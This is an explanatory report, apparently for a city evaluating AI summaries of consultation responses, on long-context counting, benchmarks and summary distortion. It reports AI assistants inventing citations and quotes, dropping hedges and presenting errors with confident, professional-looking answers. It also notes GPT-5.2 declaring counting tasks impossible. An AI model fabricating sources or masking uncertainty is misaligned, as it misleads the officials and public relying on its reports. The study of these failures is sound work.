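If a system retrieves a fixed number of passages, it can miss most of the relevant ones in a large collection, however well it ranks them. If 20 out of 100 responses ask for exemptions, 50 passages can include all of them. If 2,000 out of 10,000 do, 50 passages can include at most 2.5% of them. Retrieval can therefore be used to check whether anyone mentioned wheelchair access, but not to count how many people did.

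### Long inputs

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, designed an experiment to rule out the obvious explanation for mistakes on long inputs, which is that the model overlooks the relevant sentence. They took short problems, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

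With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. The drop persisted when blank spaces replaced the essays used as filler. It also persisted when the model's attention mechanism, which draws information from earlier tokens, could not use the filler. Then the only remaining difference from the short inputs was the distance between the evidence and the question.

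Du and colleagues report losses of between 13.9% and 85%, but the larger commercial models often did much better. With blank padding, GPT-4o added up variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini's score on school mathematics rose. Claude 3.5 was an exception, losing 67.6 points on the exam questions. The experiment shows that a model can find a passage and still use it incorrectly, but these models are all old now, so the results are little evidence of how large the loss is in current ones.

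Recent models can at least manage without long inputs. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy across a broad range of tasks when software kept their inputs short, typically at 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. The models read long material selectively, and the software regularly condensed the earlier context. Short inputs also reduced costs for three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), whose output tokens each cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

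### Fabrication by input length

A longer input also gives a model more material from which to invent a plausible answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on 172 billion tokens in total. Software generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known. Some were trick questions about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. For the city, the equivalent would be asking what the Elm Street Residents' Association thinks of the closure when no such association has written in.

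The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions to which a model gave an invented answer. These are the lowest rates that four of the models achieved at each input length:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20% | 16.88% | 27.52% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |

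GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, 1.19%, but it was not among the 11 of 35 models that could take 200,000 tokens. All 11 had rates above 10% at that length. Comparing each model with itself is more reliable, and all 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. The increase was small for some, but GLM 4.6 went from being one of the better models to inventing answers to most trap questions, even though 200,000 tokens was within its official limit.

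These rates apply only to trap questions, so a rate of 10% does not mean that one in ten answers in an ordinary report is invented. The study also did not test closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, the median open-weight model invented answers to about a quarter of the trap questions even at 32,000 tokens, and being good at finding facts did not prevent this. At that length, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of questions about a single document but invented answers to about half of the trap questions.

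Roig also tested temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Analysts often set it to zero to make results repeatable. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of comparisons, but at 128,000 and 200,000 tokens it also made models more likely to get stuck repeating text until they hit the output limit.

### Why counting degrades faster than finding one fact

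At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B correctly answered 92.86% of questions about a single document and 93.07% of questions that required counting, adding or comparing across documents. At 200,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 81.71% on the single-document questions and 60.70% on the others.

A model needs only one passage to find the bus company's address, but to count the people who want exemptions it has to judge every response, keep track of those it has already counted and add them up. If it has a 99% chance of handling each response correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of making no mistakes is 37% over 100 responses and less than one in 20,000 over 1,000.

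The city does not need a perfect count, however, and some mistakes cancel out. Let s be the true share of responses that mention a theme, r the share of those that the model recognises, and f the share of the other responses to which it wrongly gives the label. Then, on average:

reported share = r × s + f × (1 − s)

The formula does not include the number of responses, so if labelling mistakes were the only problem and happened at a constant rate, the reported percentage would be no less accurate for 10,000 responses than for 100. When the error grows with the number of responses, the model is either labelling less accurately because the input is long or failing to add up the labels correctly.

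The second failure plausibly arises from how attention combines information. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention takes a weighted average, which does not preserve a count. If half of the letters contain requests for exemptions, the average is the same for 20 letters as for 2,000.

Combining averages also requires knowing how many items went into each. In an example from Song and colleagues, one batch contains 0 and 2 and another contains only 1, so both average 1. Adding another 0 to each batch gives averages of 2/3 and 1/2, so the original averages were not enough to work out the new ones. Duplicates cause a related problem. If one resident writes twice, the second letter shifts the average even though the number of residents has not changed.

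This argument applies to a single attention step. A whole model can still keep a running tally by writing it out as it reasons, but a tally of thousands of items takes a lot of space.

### Oolong

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark (a standard test) for this kind of counting. Its synthetic half joins short texts, such as phone messages, headlines and app reviews, into long documents, with a user number and a date for each text. The model has to answer questions such as which category is the most common, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date, and it has to work out each text's category itself. The categories are easy to tell apart, and the benchmark leaves out texts that two weaker models both got wrong, so a low score mostly reflects the length of the task.

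Most models scored below 50 out of 100 at 128,000 tokens. A revised version of the results includes some newer models:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.94 | 81.94 | 62.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 55.67 | 48.02 |
| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 76.12 | 46.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.80 | 47.32 | 23.10 |

Bertsch and colleagues then gave four models the correct category of every text. Scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points, so labelling mistakes explain only a small part of the failures. The models mainly had difficulty picking out the relevant items and adding them up.

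Some low scores come from missing answers, which are much less dangerous for the city than plausible wrong numbers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit on 45% of questions while still reasoning. GPT-5.2 often described the task as impossible. It attempted only 32% of the questions and got about half of those right.

Oolong's scoring is also stricter than the city would need. An answer that is off by one gets 0.75 points and one that is off by ten gets about 0.06, whatever the size of the total. Reporting 1,790 requests for exemptions instead of 1,800 would therefore score almost nothing, even though the difference would not matter to the council.

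A more recent test shows the same decline with length. In October 2026, Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 on 30 questions per length, and its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. The same model stayed close to 0.95 throughout on RULER, an older test that mostly involves finding planted facts. The city therefore learns very little about how well a system counts from a supplier's RULER score.

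*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.4, on 50 Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens. The model got 64% right by reading the text directly. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so this is not a clear improvement on Gemini 3 Pro. Neither test included Anthropic's newer Claude Fable models.

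Tools made a bigger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 70% and 86% when software let it search the text, run programs or make further model calls. The best result came from mini-swe-agent, which gives the model the text as a file and lets it run commands and short programs. Using mini-swe-agent cost about $0.22 per question, compared with $0.69 for direct reading. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5 on documents of up to four million tokens, with 59% for direct reading and 72% for a coding agent.

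### Counting one theme across 10,000 responses

Suppose that 2,000 of the city's 10,000 respondents ask for exemptions, and the city asks a model to count them. The responses total 2.7 million tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol's context window holds only 1.05 million, so the model would have to read them in at least three batches and the city would have to add the counts. If the total came to 1,500, staff could not tell from the numbers alone which letters the model had missed, or whether it had read them all correctly and miscounted.

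Alternatively, the city could give the model one response at a time and ask only whether it requests an exemption. Ordinary code then stores each answer next to the response number and counts the requests. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the 2,000 requests and wrongly labels 2% of the other 8,000 responses as requests. The code reports 1,800 + 160 = 1,960 requests.

That total is close to the truth partly by luck, because the mistakes nearly cancel. But the city can now measure them. If staff check a random sample of labels and estimate the two rates, they can rearrange the formula for the reported share to correct the count:

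(1,960 − 0.02 × 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 2,000

The correction depends on good estimates. If staff put the rate of wrongly added labels at 3% instead of 2%, they get about 1,910.

Song and colleagues tested the adding-up step alone, using Oolong documents in which every item was already labelled. Two open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, had to choose between two answers that depended on a count or comparison. Both got all 1,200 tasks right when they wrote a program to do the calculation. When they read the records directly, their best scores were 57.4% and 79.8% on the 94 tasks that fitted into the context window, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

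Because the labels were supplied, the perfect score shows only that code adds correctly. Other errors remain:

| Source of error | Model reads everything | Model labels each response, code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lost page or garbled table | Remains | Remains |
| Misread response | Remains, hard to trace | Remains, but staff can check each label |
| Loss of accuracy on long inputs | Remains | Gone for short responses |
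| Skipped responses and wrong sums | Remains | Gone, if the code checks that every response has a label |
| One person writing twice | Remains | Remains, unless the code can match respondents |
| Response that refers to another | Model may follow the reference | Model cannot see the other response |

Even with the second method, a 60-page submission is a long input, so the city would have to split it and combine the labels for the parts into one. If it didn't combine them, a bus company that asks for an exemption in six sections would count as six respondents.

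### Questions that need several documents at once

Labelling responses separately works when each can be understood on its own. If a resident writes "I agree with everything the bus company said", the model needs the bus company's submission too. Transcripts of public meetings are even harder to label, because the meaning of a remark often depends on what somebody said ten minutes earlier.

The second half of Oolong tests models on this kind of text, using transcripts of a role-playing game show. The correct answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65 on a single episode and 54 on three. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 keyword search and code execution for up to five steps, it scored 16 points lower on single episodes than when it read the whole transcript. Pham and colleagues found that tools had mixed effects. On a task that required finding everyone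 who met several conditions, mini-swe-agent lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 58% to 42%.

Theme generation can't be done one response at a time either, because a person or program has to merge the lists of themes. Sandlund's small model also worked in short pieces and merged the results. It roughly matched GPT-5.4 on Oolong for documents longer than 40,000 tokens, but on a task that asked for the most common words in a document, its score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this drop to a merging strategy that discards information.

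A consultation tool could lose a theme in the same way. Suppose the city splits its responses into 100 batches of 100 and keeps only the ten most common themes from each batch. If two people in every batch mention wheelchair access, the theme may never make a batch's top ten, and would then be missing from the final list even though 200 people raised it.

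## How do AI summaries misinterpret their sources?

A pipeline can include every document and add up every label correctly but still write a false sentence in its report. Misreadings can also affect the counts, for example when one model summarises a 60-page submission before another labels it.

### Seven common misinterpretations

The sentences in this table are invented, but the city could plausibly receive any of them.

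| Misinterpretation | Source | Wrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "The trial may have reduced traffic near the school." | The trial reduced traffic near the school. |
| Lost negation | "I am not against closing Elm Street." | The respondent is against closing Elm Street. |
| Claim widened beyond its sample | "Eight of the 12 shopkeepers we asked lost customers during the trial." | Shopkeepers lose customers when streets close. |
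| Irony taken literally | "Wonderful, 20 more minutes a day to admire the car in front." | The respondent welcomes the longer journey. |
| Quoted view credited to the author | "My neighbour calls the scheme a way to raise money." | The respondent calls the scheme a way to raise money. |
| Two people merged | "Ms Shah wants a 7 a.m. start and Mr Cole wants a 9 a.m. finish." | Ms Shah wants the closure to run from 7 to 9 a.m. |
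| Outdated text treated as current | "As of March 2019, no bus serves Elm Street." | No bus serves Elm Street. |

A summary that drops a hedge overstates the claim, but one that drops a negation or takes a joke literally reverses it. If the city counts one supporter as an opponent, the gap between the two sides changes by two.

Most of these mistakes have appeared in real products. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, collects examples from AI assistants' answers to news questions. ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the number for "the UK and Europe". It also credited President Zelensky with a quote from a Ukrainian minister, although the article it cited named the right speaker. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor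 Orbán, although the criticism was not SVT's own. Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical website as an ordinary source, and Copilot described a vaccine trial as under way based on a 2006 article. The guide has no category for lost negation, so it doesn't show how common that mistake is.

It does document a mistake missing from the table, which is treating a source's silence on a topic as a position on it. Czech law neither permits nor forbids surrogacy, but Perplexity reported a ban. In the city's case, the report could list a bus company as opposing exemptions when the company never mentioned them.

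### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Widened claims are the best-measured item on the list. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

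- described a whole category without a quantity ("patients benefit" instead of "75% of patients benefited")
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people studied
- recommended an action.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The summaries of the same abstracts contained one much more often, especially when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies:

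| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the second request. A city therefore can't assume that adding "be accurate" to its instructions helps, and doing so may make the summaries worse.

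Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The difference in the share of summaries is smaller than this ratio suggests, since if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, 76% of the models' would have. The ratio also pools models whose individual ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

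These rates probably overstate how many summaries are seriously misleading. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" is enough to count, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claim was justified. But the most frequent change was the loss of a quantity, the same change that turns eight of 12 shopkeepers into "shopkeepers".

Newer models were not reliably better. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 generalised more than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, while the figure for ChatGPT-4.5 fell to 41%. With the plain request, Claude's figure rose from 19% in version 2 to 40% in version 3.7, although no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts in the main analysis. The comparison between generations is rough because Peters and Chin-Yee used most of the newer models through the models' websites, where the settings are unknown.

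The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. That is a good reason to use zero for short texts, but in Roig's tests this setting made some models repeat themselves endlessly on very long texts.

### AI assistants' answers about the news

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks).

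The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with those quotes, such as words the speaker never used.

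The 45% does not predict how often the city's own tool would misinterpret its sources. It includes answers with no links, and the assistants had to find their sources on the web, whereas the city supplies the documents. The 20% accuracy figure is closer to a misinterpretation rate, but it also includes facts that were only out of date. The journalists knew their employers' reporting well, which helps in spotting distortions, but broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work.

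How often the answers had significant problems depended heavily on the type of question. Not counting problems with sourcing, journalists found them in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Analysts mostly ask a consultation tool questions like the first, about who argues what.

The assistants had improved since the BBC ran a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that failed to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but this could be chance, as there were 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, so the comparison may understate the progress.

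Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relied on the October 2025 results. There has been a Polish repetition, however. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes how the readership research company PBC put 60 questions to each of three assistants. These are the shares of answers with at least one significant problem:

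| Assistant | EBU, 18 countries | PBC, Poland |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 55% |
| Copilot | 37% | not tested |
| Gemini | 76% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 25% |
| All | 45% | 46% |

The totals match partly by coincidence, because ChatGPT did much worse in Poland and Gemini much better. The match is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is systemic than Markowska suggests. Both studies do support the more modest claim that serious errors are common in every assistant they tested.

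The fact-checking charity Full Fact has since begun a longer test, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both kinds of error appear in the table of misinterpretations.

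### Citations that don't exist and citations that don't support the claim

If the city's report cites response 10,412 when only 10,000 people responded, a line of code can detect the invented citation. But if the report cites the carer's letter for the claim that "care workers support the closure", the letter exists, so somebody has to read it to notice that it expresses only one carer's conditional support.

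AI news assistants have cited sources that do not exist and real sources that do not support their claims. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the EU's "enlargement goals for 2040", but neither the article nor the policy exists. In another answer, it claimed that Orbán had weakened the judiciary and cited a Finnish reporter's real article, which did not discuss this. Gemini once cited another Gemini answer as the source for a statement about Greenland.

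*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures the first mistake in deep-research agents, which plan their own searches and write long cited reports. The researchers tested every link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

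| Agent | Links per report | Dead links | Of all links, invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

An average Gemini report therefore contained about 15 invented links, and an average OpenAI report contained one or two. The archive is incomplete, so some of the links counted as invented may have led to pages that once existed.

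Rao and colleagues report that deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that run an ordinary web search. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the search models, so the difference seems to depend on how each product handles links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited.

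Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three search models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visits, though most of these pages probably exist. A much smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

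None of this measures the second mistake, because Rao and colleagues did not check whether the pages that opened supported the claims attached to them. A report whose links all work can pass their test and still misrepresent its sources. The EBU's 31% for sourcing is the nearest figure, but it comes from ordinary assistants and combines unsupported claims with missing and unverifiable sources. An agent's rate of unsupported claims could be higher or lower.

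### Different summaries of the same text

Checking only one summary can also mislead a tester, because that summary may happen to be better than most. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had three small models summarise 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 Indian court judgments 100 times each, with the same prompt and settings. One program scored how well the source supported each summary, from 0 to 1, and another scored how close the summary was in meaning to a human-written one.

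For one news article, these were the gaps between the highest and lowest of the 100 scores:

| Model | Support from the source | Closeness to the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

Gemma 3's summaries all had much the same gist, but their support scores ranged from almost zero to almost the maximum. A reader comparing two of them could easily miss that only one was faithful to the source. The scores usually varied less for medical papers and judgments, perhaps because those summaries are longer, so a single false sentence affects the score less.

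These are extreme values from 100 attempts, and the scoring programs also make mistakes. The models had only three to four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the large models that a city would probably use may vary much less.

Averages over many texts are steadier than individual summaries. When Peters and Chin-Yee repeated their test on the same abstracts, the models' tendency to overgeneralise did not change significantly. The city's tool could therefore make errors at a stable rate but in different places each time it runs. If the city has already published a draft, rerunning the tool to fix one sentence could introduce a mistake elsewhere.

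### The errors that experts notice

Writers are best placed to catch misinterpretations of their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to write questions about their own papers and judge a model's answers. From 68 answers, they listed 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, fabrications, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine papers, formatting problems and system failures. They then tried out the list with ten other scientists at NASA.

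Without seeing the list, all ten noticed places where the model had misunderstood a paper. Eight noticed that it had missed a main point, and eight noticed that it had misread a question. Some mistakes came from combining papers, such as attributing a method from one paper to an experiment in another.

Hardly any of the scientists noticed false citation details, such as wrong authors, dates or journals. One did because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong. After the researchers handed out a checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, though only five appear in its text. Part of the increase may come from reading the answers a second time. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, is old and small, so the study is better evidence of what people overlook than of how often current models fail.

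These scientists were checking answers about papers they had written, so they knew the source material far better than a council officer would when checking a summary of 10,000 letters from strangers.

### Why a fluent, fully cited summary can still mislead

In one answer that the EBU's reviewers examined, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Only 29 of those events had enough data to assess, so the finding was 25 out of 29, or 86%, not the 11% that the answer implied. Both of ChatGPT's numbers were in the source, so checking each one against the cited page would not have revealed the error.

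An answer can also be true and well sourced but address a different question from the one asked. One of the NASA scientists asked how a certain optical component is made and got a correct description of its properties and uses. Similarly, if the city asks why residents oppose the closure, a report on what they want instead doesn't answer the question, even if every quotation is genuine.

Longer reports are more likely to contain an error, because each additional statement could be wrong. If each statement has an independent 98% chance of being right, a report with 40 statements has a 55% chance of containing at least one error, although it will probably look more thorough than a shorter one.

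This may partly explain a finding by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. In May 2026 it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so human reviewers need to confirm the result.

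The tone of an AI assistant's answer gives little warning that it may be wrong. The assistants in the EBU study declined to answer 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier test, and reviewers complained that the answers rarely indicated when the facts were unknown. If a summary also drops the hedge from a comment such as "I'm not sure, but the trial may have helped", readers can't tell that the writer was unsure and may give the remark as much weight as any other finding.

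Staff would find the dropped hedge by following the citations, because the original wording is still in the letter. Points that the report leaves out have no citation to follow, so to find them staff have to take a sample of the letters and look for each one's main points in the report.

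## Whose views are lost when thousands of texts become one summary?

Suppose 1,500 of the city's 10,000 respondents think the city has no right to close streets, and the report mentions only requests for exemptions and better buses. Hundreds of letters made each request, so what the report includes is true, but a councillor who reads only the report will not learn that 1,500 people reject the scheme.

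Checking each sentence of the report against the letters cannot reveal that the views of 1,500 people are missing. This check measures only the report's precision, which here is 100%. The omission lowers the report's recall but leaves no sentence for the checker to reject. The sentence "some respondents opposed the closure" would also pass, whether 15 people opposed it or 1,500.

When a summary leaves out a group, it can also lose that group's arguments. In public comments on US federal rules, no single group raises the full set of concerns. *DOCKET* (2026) reports that companies write mainly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal powers and trade unions about safety.

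### The audit of Canada's AI consultation

In October 2025, the Canadian government asked the public 26 questions about its next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people sent over 64,600 answers. According to the official report by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), language models from four companies sorted the answers into themes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages.

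*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compares two of the report's summaries with what people had written. One summary covers education and skills, the other safe AI and public trust, and each is six sentences long. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one response and removed those that were in French, off-topic, duplicated or shorter than five words. That left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. These 5,253 responses came from about 2,860 people, 2,392 of whom answered on both topics.

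Software then turned every response and every summary sentence into a list of numbers, as retrieval software does. The coverage score of response i is its similarity to the closest summary sentence:

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers for the response, sⱼ is the list for summary sentence j, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A response counts as excluded if its score is more than one standard deviation below the mean score.

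Suppose the city's summary has two sentences, one about exemptions and one about buses, and that five responses get these scores:

| Response | Exemptions sentence | Buses sentence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer who needs to drive | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bus passenger | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Parent with a disabled child | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Shopkeeper who needs deliveries | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
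| Opponent of any closure | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The mean coverage is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the threshold is 0.39 and only the opponent falls below it. If the city published a much vaguer summary and every score dropped by 0.20, the threshold would drop by 0.20 too, and the opponent would still be the only one excluded.

The threshold therefore makes the overall exclusion rate nearly useless as a measure of a summary's quality. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean, and Mahajan counted 16.9% of the education responses and 15.3% of the trust responses as excluded. The audit can still show which responses were excluded.

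### Which groups had low coverage

Mahajan's software sorted the responses into nine groups for education and seven for trust, based on similarity of meaning. These are some of the results:

| Topic | Group | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
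| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

The four critical groups with exclusion rates between 33% and 88% wrote a fifth of all responses but account for about two-thirds of the excluded ones. The pattern has exceptions, although Mahajan calls it "unambiguous". The summary covered one sceptical group almost completely, while half the responses from a group that wanted transparency and regulation fell below the threshold. The group names are also rough, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them after seeing only ten responses from each group.

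A low similarity score doesn't prove that a summary leaves out a view. Mahajan gives the example of a respondent who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "concerns about job displacement" covers this point in more general words, but would get only a moderate score. The official trust summary says that many people expressed "strong skepticism toward generative AI". Another part of the report, which Mahajan did not audit, describes respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism. A reader of the whole report would therefore know that critics took part, but might not know that some doubted whether anyone can hold technology companies to account.

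The choice of software affects results for groups less than results for individuals. When Mahajan repeated the scoring with two other programs, the same groups did badly. The two programs agreed with the original program about whether a response was excluded 86% to 91% of the time, but if each program excludes about 16% of responses, they would agree 73% of the time by chance.

Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 had low coverage on both. If low coverage on one topic were unrelated to low coverage on the other, the number would be about 54. Mahajan suspects that writing style is partly responsible, since the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones. Another possible explanation is that people who reject AI in schools tend to reject it elsewhere too.

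### The comparison with random responses

Mahajan also tested whether six responses picked at random would represent the public better than the six official sentences. A program drew six responses, treated them as the summary, recalculated everyone's coverage and repeated this 2,000 times. For education, mean coverage was 0.565 with random responses and 9.1% lower, at 0.514, with the official summary. For trust, it was 0.579 with random responses and 8.0% lower, at 0.533, with the official summary.

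The official summary and the random draws both had only six items, which is very few for seven or nine groups of opinion. But the comparison is unfair in other ways. Respondents often write in the first person about their own lives, and similarity scores pick up style as well as content, so a random response may score well simply because it sounds like the others. A response can also contain answers to three questions, whereas each item in the official summary is a single sentence. Mahajan's methods include a style check that rescores the official summary after a model has rewritten it, but the main text gives no result.

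The gap is also only about two standard deviations of the random draws. If the draws followed a bell curve, roughly one in 50 would do worse than the official summary, although Mahajan reports a probability below one in 1,000.

A third test compared key phrases in the education summary with those in the responses. About 77% of the summary's phrases also appeared in the responses, but only 13% of the respondents' phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan considers this "inconsistent with good-faith compression". That conclusion seems wrong, because even the fairest six-sentence summary would leave out most of what thousands of people wrote. The software extracted 2,272 phrases from the responses and only 30 from the summary.

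The differences between groups are the best evidence in the audit, because every group's responses were compared with the same six sentences. Critics may still write in a style further from official prose, which could also lower their scores. Someone could check this by reading the roughly 170 low-scoring responses in the distrust group and looking for their main points in the report. The city could also use coverage scores to choose which letters staff should read before approving a summary.

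### Whether the AI or the staff removed the disagreement

Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise. The audit can't establish this, because staff refined the AI's analysis and drafted the report from its output, sometimes copying it and sometimes paraphrasing. There is also no summary written by people alone to compare the report with.

*An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), by the law professor Michael Geist, suggests that the staff or their instructions may be why disagreement was lost. The government had also asked 28 experts for advice and used the same AI-assisted approach to summarise their 32 reports. Geist asked ChatGPT and Perplexity for the main themes and areas of disagreement in these reports. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow Canadian companies down, but the official summary presents trust as a shared goal.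 Geist is one critic, and part of his evidence comes from AI summaries, but the exercise suggests that models can report disagreement when asked.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada condensed the report further in a web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, which reduces the trust section to three bullet points. These mention oversight, risks and compliance but omit the "strong skepticism".

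There is also evidence that models underrepresent minority views even when officials don't influence the summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and asked the people who wrote them whether they held a minority view. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well. Part of this is unavoidable, since a short summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will have little room for rare ones. That is acceptable if a council wants to know the most common request, but not if it wants to hear every serious objection.

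Numbers would help readers judge how much support each view has. The Canadian report gives no figures for its themes, so BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the responses. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts are crude, because a person who writes "privacy" may be praising a company's privacy policy. Still, they suggest that economic benefits and harms came up about equally often, which readers could not have learned from the official report.

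### Four models, four sets of themes

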